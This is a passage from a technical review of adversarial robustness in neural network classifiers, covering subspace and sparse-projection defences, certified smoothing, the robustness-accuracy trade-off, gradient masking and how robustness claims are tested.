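An ordinary principal component usually combines nearly all the pixels, while a sparse one combines only a few. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared the two as inputs to a small network with two hidden layers. They used MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs, and kept 100 to 200 components.

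They attacked the projection and the network together with FGSM, 40-step PGD, a 20-step attack with momentum, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Under FGSM on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary components and above 95% with sparse ones. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary components and around 70% with sparse ones. Sparse components also did better on the aeroplanes and frogs, but the advantage under Square Attack was small.

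As with a linear classifier's score, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change an image's projection onto a component by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the component's entries. For a component of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels, that sum is 28. Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the entries on MNIST, or 39 pixels, which limits the sum to about 6.2. With ε = 0.1, an attack can change the projection by up to 2.8 for the evenly spread component and about 0.62 for the sparse one.

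The argument does not apply to ℓ2 attacks, because an ℓ2 perturbation can move any component of length 1 by ε, however many pixels the component uses. Steunou and colleagues argue that zeros in the projection matrix reduce the relevant ℓ2 norms too, but their definition fixes each component's length at 1, so the remaining entries have to grow. They measured some benefit under ℓ2 attacks, but less than under ℓ∞ attacks.

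They compared the two projections only with each other. Their results support choosing sparse components over ordinary ones, but do not show how either compares with a network that receives the whole image or with adversarial training.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, proves that no perturbation in a stated region can change the label. Pfrommer and colleagues wanted such a proof partly because other researchers had broken an earlier projection defence with an attack designed for it. That defence kept the strongest frequency components of an image to resist attacks on a few pixels.

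They started from randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. A small perturbation moves the centre of the noise only slightly, so it can change the average by only a limited amount. If the leading class is far enough ahead, its lead guarantees the label within some ℓ2 radius R. Projected randomised smoothing adds the noise to the coordinates Vᵀx instead of to the pixels, and then reconstructs the image from the noisy coordinates. The guarantee covers every perturbation with

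‖Vᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

In the two-value example, a radius of 0.05 would cover every perturbation that changes the first value by at most 0.05, however much it changes the second. The program estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. If the samples do not support a prediction at that level, the classifier abstains.

On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 directions. Clean accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing, and the median volume of the certified region rose from 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ to at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵. In 3,072 dimensions, this increase of 1,202 orders of magnitude is equivalent to making a region only about 2.5 times as wide in every direction.

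The extra volume also comes from the discarded directions. Within the kept subspace, where an attacker can still perturb the image, the certified radii were similar to those of ordinary smoothing. The method therefore proves robustness to a large class of perturbations that ordinary smoothing does not cover, but hardly improves the guarantee against the worst perturbation of a given ℓ2 length.

### Encouraging low-rank features

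A projection can also act on features inside the network. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, instead trained the network to produce features that already lie near a low-dimensional subspace. They added two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images:

‖Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖² + |1 − ‖a‖|.

Here a is the feature vector, b is a learned shift, and W is a matrix whose rank the program limits after each update. The first term is small only if the low-rank matrix can reproduce the features. The network could make this term small by shrinking the features towards zero, so the second term keeps their length near 1. The program discards W after training and does not project the features at test time.

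With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these terms raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 31.0% to 78.5%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 95.4%. However, perturbations made on the unregularised network reduced the regularised network's accuracy to 56.8%. A white-box attacker could use those perturbations too, so the robust accuracy cannot exceed 56.8%. At 20/255, accuracy was 76.6% under PGD and 20.6% under the transferred perturbations, and the gaps at both sizes suggest gradient masking.

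Sanyal and colleagues also built a network with an explicit low-rank layer, which does project the features. This network was less robust than the regularised network and sometimes less than the ordinary one. They think this happened because the layer blocked useful gradients early in training. The regularised network also controlled the length of its features, so its apparent advantage may not come from low rank alone.

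### Subspace Defense

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined a learned feature projection with adversarial training. They tested it on text with BERT-base, a language model that summarises each text as a vector of 768 features, so their results do not directly measure robustness in image classifiers.

They first compared the features of sentences before and after an attack. The singular values of the clean features and of the perturbations fell quickly, while those of the attacked features fell more slowly. They inferred that clean features and perturbations occupy small subspaces that hardly overlap. This is plausible, because sums of vectors from two different subspaces span a larger one, but the singular values do not measure the overlap. It could be measured by calculating the share of each perturbation's squared length that lies inside the clean subspace.

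Their defence learns the projection during training. Two linear layers reduce the feature vector h to r numbers and expand it again:

ĥ = W₂(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The classifier receives only ĥ. Accuracy and robustness were both highest when r was between 5 and 10. The training loss is

L_adv + ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·HSIC(ĥ, h − ĥ),

where L_adv is the cross-entropy on adversarial examples and λ sets the weight of the last term. The middle term, the reconstruction loss, makes ĥ retain as much of h as possible. By itself, it could also retain features that carry perturbations.

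The last term, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), penalises any statistical dependence between the kept part and the discarded part. It measures whether texts that are similar in one part also tend to be similar in the other. Principal component analysis guarantees only that the two parts are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. Suppose the kept coordinate is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the discarded coordinate is its square minus 2/3. Their correlation is zero, but the first completely determines the second, and HSIC would detect this dependence.

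The network trains together with the projection, so it can also reduce both terms by producing features that already lie in the subspace. The projection would then remove nothing, and any robustness would have to come from the features rather than from filtering.

Zheng and colleagues used three attacks that replace words or introduce misspellings. The attacks repeatedly queried the defended model, including its projection, but did not use its gradients. Under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, the method was more robust than all four competing defences on five of six datasets. On the sixth, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, it reached 34.1%, compared with 47.2% for the best competitor. These figures may overstate the method's robustness because it was not tested against a gradient attack designed for the projection.

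### Separating projection from adversarial training

Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows accuracy under the TextFooler attack on film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News) and short sentences from film reviews (SST-2). The adversarial training uses FreeLB, a gradient-based method for language models.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
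| Ordinary | 5.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial training only | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial training and projection, without HSIC | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Projection and HSIC, without adversarial training | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| All three | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |

Projection with HSIC adds 26 to 40 points to ordinary training, and adversarial training alone adds 19 to 29. Adding projection with HSIC to adversarial training gains another 44 points on IMDB, 16 on AG News and 14 on SST-2. On AG News and SST-2, the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two techniques protect against some of the same attacks.

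In the table, HSIC contributes more to the improvement than the projection does, although Zheng and colleagues credit most of it to the projection. Adding the projection alone to adversarial training raises accuracy by only 6.6 points on IMDB and 4.1 on AG News, and lowers it by 2.9 on SST-2. Adding HSIC then raises it by between 12 and 37 points. The smallest of these differences are uncertain, because the full method's accuracy on SST-2 is 46.3% in the main results but 43.6% in this comparison.

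For images, *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* and the 2018 and 2025 experiments with D3, low-rank features and sparse components all tested their methods without adversarial training. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) combines projection with adversarial training. For each image, the method finds the nearest features from another class and removes the component of the image's own features in that direction before computing the loss. The paper reports consistent gains in robust accuracy over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This suggests that projection can improve adversarial training on images too, but the method removes one direction per image instead of keeping a small subspace for the whole dataset, so we can't attribute the gain to a learned subspace of clean features.

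## What robustness costs in accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and measured 95.29% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 85.49% with the method of Mądry and colleagues. Newer methods still reduce clean accuracy, and none of those in the table from Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, which used the smaller ResNet-18, exceeded 82.4%.

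*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. Because the comparison was between different architectures, it does not show how robust training affects a given network. Researchers still disagree about whether making a network robust must reduce its accuracy on clean images.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

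*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

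When y is +1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, lowers every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that uses the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Combining the two sources does not help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The attack makes an example whose first feature is correct look exactly like an unmodified example of the other class whose first feature is wrong. These unmodified examples make up 5% of the data, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of the data, so it mislabels at most a fifth of them. It therefore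 mislabels at least four fifths of the attacked examples, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. The limit rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%.

This limit follows from the data distribution, so more data cannot remove it. Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the more predictive features. Adding weaker features raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results support the mechanism, though only for linear classifiers and digits.

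### Two kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary within the budget.

In one toy problem, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so it is more robust.

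The split holds for every classifier by definition, so it does not prove that reducing one part must increase the other. It does suggest a way to control the balance. The training method TRADES minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ)·max L(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the network's output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the output under the worst perturbation. Raising 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. These are the errors of three WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 0.031, or about 8/255:

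| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 11.36% | 39.50% | 50.86% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

With 1/λ = 1, TRADES has slightly lower natural and boundary error than the older method, so the older network had not reached an unavoidable limit. Raising 1/λ from 1 to 6 increases natural error by 3.7 points and reduces boundary error by 11.2 points.

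The exchange gets worse as robustness increases. Zhang and colleagues also varied 1/λ for ResNet-18:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers the network's clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises its robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

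### Are the classes too close together?

In both toy problems, a permitted perturbation can turn an example of one class into what looks like an ordinary example of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, including TRADES lead author Hongyang Zhang, argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images are different.

In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest such distance is three times the budget once three faulty examples are removed.

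They then proved that enough separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the label stays correct.

The proof covers all possible images, but the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but I think it is more serious than they say.

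A sample from the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that problem is both very accurate and robust. Two examples with different labels typically differ by about 5.6 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, which is over 90 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. In high dimensions, almost any two independent examples are far apart in ℓ∞ distance, because a large difference in one feature is enough.

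The training results of Yang and colleagues are better evidence. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93% of attacked ones, but 83.5% of clean test images and 43.5% of attacked ones. An undefended network reached 93.8% on clean test images. The robust network could evidently classify both clean and attacked versions of images it had trained on, but it was much less accurate on new ones. But a flexible network might also memorise a sample from the toy problem, so this gap alone does not settle the dispute.

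Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with 1/λ = 6 from 84.5% to 84.7% and its PGD-10 accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. With standard adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robustness. The highest clean accuracy of any robust network with dropout was 86.4%, seven points below that of the undefended network.

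### Limited data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that people are both accurate and robust classifiers, since they do not notice adversarial perturbations. With enough data, then, robustness should not reduce a network's accuracy on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this argument, pointing out that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

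A small regression problem shows how, when data is limited, adding a correct example can increase the error even though a perfect solution exists. Suppose the true value is y = 2a + c for an input (a, b, c), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Many weights fit this example, and a learner that selects the smallest ones returns (0, 0, 1). If we add a second correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with y = 2, the smallest weights that fit both are (1, 1, 1). The weight of a moves closer to its true value of 2, but the weight of b rises from its true value of 0 to 1. If a² averages 1 and b² averages 9, and the inputs are uncorrelated, the mean squared error rises from 4 to 10.

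Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, and these can likewise increase the clean error. A third example that separated a from b would remove the error. The effect also depends on the direction of the added example. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a single extra example along a principal component of the data cannot increase the clean error in this linear setting. Here, adding (1, 0, 0) would have reduced the error to 0, and adding (0, 1, 0) would have left it at 4.

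On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they used more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and hurt it on the full datasets. Neither result shows what would happen with unlimited data, because both sets of measurements stop at the size of the dataset and a shrinking gap may level off above zero.

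Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary network labels a large set of extra images, and the robust network is then trained to keep its predictions close to those labels. On CIFAR-10, this improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every training-set size. Yang and colleagues tried a version without extra images and got only 83.9% to 85.1% clean accuracy, so the extra images probably matter a lot.

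### Large budgets and small networks

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) is a theoretical study of linear regression under ℓ2 attacks. It draws a new example for every update, so training never runs short of data. When training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty can make clean predictions worse however much data there is.

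Whether robustness reduces clean accuracy depends on the attack budget ε, as an example with one input shows. Let the input x be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let the true value be x itself, and let the model predict wx. If an attack can shift x by up to ε, the largest error is |w − 1|·|x| + ε|w|. With ε = 0.5, the weight that minimises the mean square of this error is still 1, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. With ε = 1, the best weight is 0.5, and every clean prediction is half what it should be. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right, for different budgets.

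Network size may also affect how much clean accuracy is lost. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a claim that robustness may need exponentially more parameters than clean accuracy, but its experiments leave out adversarially trained networks. Yang and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST, using TRADES with 1/λ = 6. A small network had 97.5% clean accuracy, against 99.2% with ordinary training. A larger network had 99.6% with TRADES and 99.5% without. The small network also misclassified 2.5% of its training images, so it was probably too small to be both accurate and robust. Size is a less convincing explanation for the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the robust networks fitted nearly all the clean training images.

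### What Sub-AT costs

Li and colleagues include no undefended network in their tables, so estimating how much clean accuracy Sub-AT loses requires results from other experiments. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with the weakest penalty had 91.31% clean accuracy, and an undefended one should do at least as well. The undefended WideResNet, a larger network, reached 95.29%. Fast Sub-AT had 82.36% at its best checkpoint with PreActResNet-18, so the estimated loss is roughly 9 to 13 points. The training recipes differ, and Li and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images for validation, so part of this gap may be unrelated to robustness.

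On CIFAR-10, confining the weights to a subspace seems to lower clean accuracy only slightly more than ordinary adversarial training does. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint was 80.50% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 80.46% for the subspace version. Fast AT with a cyclic learning rate, which avoided the collapse, had the same clean accuracy as Fast Sub-AT (82.36%) but lower PGD-50 accuracy (45.82% compared with 48.22%). On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD-10 Sub-AT gained 0.7 points of robust accuracy over ordinary PGD-10 training but lost 1.9 points of clean accuracy.

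Training with larger perturbations in Sub-AT increases robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. The table gives results for the best checkpoints of Fast Sub-AT on CIFAR-10. The attacks in the last two columns always use a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.36% | 48.22% | 44.20% |
| 12/255 | 80.74% | 50.38% | 45.84% |
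| 16/255 | 78.64% | 51.46% | 46.11% |

Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowers clean accuracy by 1.62 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.64. Raising it again to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 2.10 points and raises AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.27. Li and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.45 points over five runs, so this last gain could be chance. Under PGD-50, the gain from 12/255 to 16/255 is 1.08 points, which makes the trade-off look much better.

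As on Tiny-ImageNet, using a subspace from PGD-10 training helps more than using a larger budget. In that subspace, Fast Sub-AT with a training budget of 12/255 reached 81.02% clean accuracy and 48.58% under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than with the same budget in the Fast AT subspace, and higher than the 80.50% and 47.29% from PGD-10 training itself. This took 3.9 hours in total, compared with 1.0 hour for the runs in the table.

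### When higher clean accuracy is a bad sign

Comparing final checkpoints can overstate how much clean accuracy Sub-AT loses. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD-10 training ended with 82.92% clean accuracy, 2.45 points above PGD-10 Sub-AT's 80.47%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.8 points lower. The ordinary network had gained 2.42 points of clean accuracy since its best checkpoint, while robust overfitting lowered its robust accuracy. Sub-AT's clean accuracy hardly changed.

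Fast AT is the extreme case, ending with 89.93% clean accuracy and no robustness. Comparing clean accuracy is informative only when the networks are similarly robust or when one is better on both measures.

Losing robustness does not always improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with an ℓ2 budget, ordinary multi-step adversarial training lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 4.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack between its best and final checkpoints. On the same dataset, Fast AT's robustness collapsed and it ended with 46.46% clean accuracy, while Fast Sub-AT stayed robust and ended with 53.09%.

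### The Householder method on MNIST

Johnson and Rim report 99.53% clean accuracy for the network trained with the Householder penalty on output directions and 99.48% for the undefended network, a difference of five of the 10,000 test images. Networks trained with 40 and 3 PGD steps had 99.46% and 99.43%. All four results are within ten images of one another, and Johnson and Rim rightly call the ordering inconclusive.

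At first, with fixed settings for its strength and scale, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1% to 2%, or roughly 100 to 200 more errors. The researchers got the final figure after tuning these settings and choosing the best of 25 random starts by validation accuracy, a choice that favours networks with high clean accuracy.

MNIST is a poor test of whether the tuned method avoids the trade-off. The undefended network makes only 52 errors, which leaves almost no room for improvement, and the digits are easy enough to classify without fragile features. Even 40-step PGD training lowers accuracy by only 0.02 points on MNIST, whereas adversarial training lowers it by about ten points on CIFAR-10. Experiments with TRADES show that accuracy on MNIST can still fall when the network is very small or the penalty is heavy, but the lack of a drop in a larger network is weak evidence that the method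 avoids the trade-off. Johnson and Rim themselves call for tests on datasets with a pronounced trade-off.

### Why training along the manifold can help

Unlike ordinary adversarial training, Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold training improved clean accuracy. The perturbed images are plausible members of the same class, so they work like extra training data.

The toy problem with one reliable feature suggests why training on perturbations along the data manifold need not lower clean accuracy. An ℓ∞ attacker shifts all 10,000 weak features towards the wrong class, so a robust classifier has to stop using them. A perturbation along the manifold would instead replace them with another typical set from the correct class. Their average would still indicate the right label, so the classifier could go on using it and keep its 99.9% clean accuracy. It would also remain as vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attack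 as before, much like the networks of Stutz and colleagues.

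## How robustness claims are tested and where tests mislead

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD but only 44.04% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack found more of the network's errors, and a stronger attack could find still more.

A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but the network may also be vulnerable on images where the attack fails. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Combining attacks can lower this bound. If one attack fools the network on 40 of 100 images and another on 45, with 30 in common, accuracy is 60% under the first and 55% under the second, but 45% when an image counts as correct only if both attacks fail.

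Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so it does not reliably rank two networks. A network with 51% accuracy under some attack may have a true robust accuracy of 30%, while one with 50% under the same attack may have 45%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to show that no attack can succeed, while one successful attack is enough to break a defence. A certificate would give a lower limit on robust accuracy, but neither Sub-AT nor the Householder method provides one.

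### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A gradient attack fails if the gradient does not lead it towards higher loss, even if there are adversarial examples nearby. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Values of 0.32 and 0.33 both become 0.3, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. But the network is no safer, because changing the pixel to 0.36 still changes the rounded value to 0.4. Athalye and colleagues get around such a step by running it normally in the forward pass and treating it as leaving the image unchanged in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.

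Randomness can also hide the gradient, because a single gradient reflects only one random draw, but the attacker can average the gradients from many draws. Some other defences clean the image by running a network repeatedly, which makes the computation so deep that its gradients vanish or explode. The attacker then searches over a different variable, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the repeated runs.

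Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking of this kind. The researchers' new attacks reduced accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. One of the other two defences, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The same paper lists five warning signs of masking:

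- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation does not succeed on every image.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

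The low-rank feature network of Sanyal and colleagues shows the second sign, because perturbations made using another network did more damage than a direct PGD attack did.

A network that has gone through catastrophic overfitting can pass the first of these tests, because FGSM fails against it and PGD-10 succeeds, which is the normal order. A weaker iterative attack can be misleading. In Pan's runs, the network had 86% accuracy against a three-step PGD attack after the collapse. With steps of 2/255, that attack can change a pixel value by at most 6/255, so it cannot reach the edge of the budget if it starts from the original image.

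Running PGD for more steps makes the test more reliable, but even 50 steps can overestimate robustness. Two of Pan's networks that collapsed without resets had 25.6% and 24.6% accuracy under PGD-50, but 7.6% and 7.5% under AutoAttack. In the four runs with the resetting rule, none of which collapsed, accuracy under the two attacks differed by about four percentage points. A much larger difference is a reason to suspect gradient masking.

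Passing all five tests does not rule out gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject noise into the network and objected that researchers had begun to treat the tests as sufficient. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the tests might not cover every case.

### Attacks built for one defence

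An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

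The tools for these attacks already existed, but the original tests misused them. Some researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had chosen a loss that does not measure whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the scores of three classes are (5, 4, 1), the first class is correct, and the attack tries to make the correct score as low as possible. Even a perfect search would pick a perturbation that gives (3, 2, 1), which leaves the label unchanged, over one that gives (4.8, 4.9, 1), which changes it.

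Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The same limit applies to AutoAttack, which is a fixed set of attacks. The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard therefore treat AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and invite adaptive tests especially where AutoAttack's warnings suggest that it overestimates robustness.

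How much an attack needs to be tailored depends on what the defence does at test time. Principal-component filters, D3 and Subspace Defense all change the image or its features before classification, so an attack has to account for the projection. Sub-AT and the Householder method change only the training and produce an ordinary network with no filter or randomness, so AutoAttack can attack all of it without modification. This rules out gradient masking by a filter or randomness at test time, but not masking learned in training, which FGSM training can cause.

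Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining a new defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training cannot reliably get past the new defence, the network does not learn to resist stronger attacks. A combined method therefore has to outperform adversarial training alone under a strong attack, not just an undefended network.

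### When the attack reverses the ranking

Li and colleagues compared single-step Sub-AT with ordinary PGD-10 training under two attacks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at the best checkpoints, with an attack budget of 8/255. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Training | Source of the weight subspace | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | none | 50.79% | 47.29% | 3.50 |
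| Fast Sub-AT, 8/255 | Fast AT | 48.22% | 44.20% | 4.02 |
| Fast Sub-AT, 16/255 | Fast AT | 51.46% | 46.11% | 5.35 |
| Fast Sub-AT, 14/255 | GAT | 53.35% | 47.25% | 6.10 |
| Fast Sub-AT, 16/255 | PGD-10 | 54.17% | 49.14% | 5.03 |

Fast Sub-AT with a training budget of 16/255 is 0.67 points more accurate than PGD-10 training under PGD-50, but 1.18 points less accurate under AutoAttack. When the subspace comes from GAT, Fast Sub-AT leads by 2.56 points under PGD-50 but trails by 0.04 points, or four test images, under AutoAttack. It stays ahead under both attacks only when the subspace comes from PGD-10 training.

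In the Fast AT subspace, the difference between PGD and AutoAttack results grows with the training budget, so part of the gain from a larger budget is evidently resistance to PGD in particular. AutoAttack may find more errors because it also uses a loss that does not fade when the network is very confident, but Li and colleagues do not report its four attacks separately.

"Subspace Adversarial Training" bases its claim of an advantage over multi-step training mainly on PGD-50 and calls Sub-AT's AutoAttack result very competitive, which is fair for a gap of about one point. The ranking does not reverse at the final checkpoints, where PGD-10 training has overfitted and Fast Sub-AT at 16/255 leads it by 8.7 points under PGD-50 and 5.0 under AutoAttack.

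Rankings also change with the attack in Pan and Yao's benchmark. SSAT, a single-step method that checks points along the FGSM step and picks a suitable length, had 51.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50, compared with 46.3% for PGD training without averaged weights. Under AutoAttack, SSAT had 38.3% and the same PGD training had 44.3%. LIET led PGD training with averaged weights by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trailed it by 0.5 under AutoAttack.

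PGD can fail badly even on a network with no defence, and extra steps do not make up for an unsuitable loss or step size. Johnson and Rim attacked their undefended MNIST network with 20 runs of 1,000 PGD steps at a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The attack succeeded on 9.79% of the test images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01%. AutoAttack uses about 1,900 gradient iterations per image, plus up to 5,000 queries, so PGD took roughly ten times as many gradient steps and succeeded about a third as often.

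Comparing the networks under different attacks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the Householder penalty. The undefended network had 89.7% accuracy under PGD and the Householder network had 88.5% under AutoAttack, which would make the penalty look slightly harmful. Under AutoAttack, the undefended network had 71.5% accuracy, 17 points lower than the Householder network.

### What a subspace method has to pass

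Training only on perturbations within a subspace leaves a weakness that ordinary tests may miss. In the earlier linear example, training within the first axis changed the weights from (3, 4) to (1, 4). An attack along the second axis does 4 units of damage before and after this training. To test for this weakness, one runs PGD but removes the part of each step that lies inside the subspace.

If attacks over the whole budget were perfect, there would be no need for a separate attack confined to directions outside the training subspace, because the full attack could also use those perturbations. But real attacks follow gradients, and training may have made the gradients misleading along the directions it covered. If the confined attack succeeds more often than the full one, the full attack missed adversarial examples within its budget, just as when a black-box attack beats a white-box one.

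Five checks cover the main risks:

| Check | Sub-AT (weight subspace) | Householder method (input directions) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attack over the whole budget | AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack on MNIST |
| New attack confined to directions outside the subspace | Not applicable | Not done |
| Other norms and larger budgets | Partly | Yes, up to 0.150 |
| Several seeds | Five runs | One network, selected from 25 |
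| Separate data for choosing the checkpoint | A tenth of the training images | Selection by validation accuracy |

The second check does not apply to Sub-AT, which restricts the weights and not the perturbations.

Johnson and Rim's projection test, described earlier, comes close to this check, but it altered existing perturbations made for the undefended network, so it does not show where the trained network is weak. Their AutoAttack tests of the trained network include the other 777 directions but do not isolate them. An attack restricted to those directions would take little work, because the trained network already computes the seven to exclude for each image.

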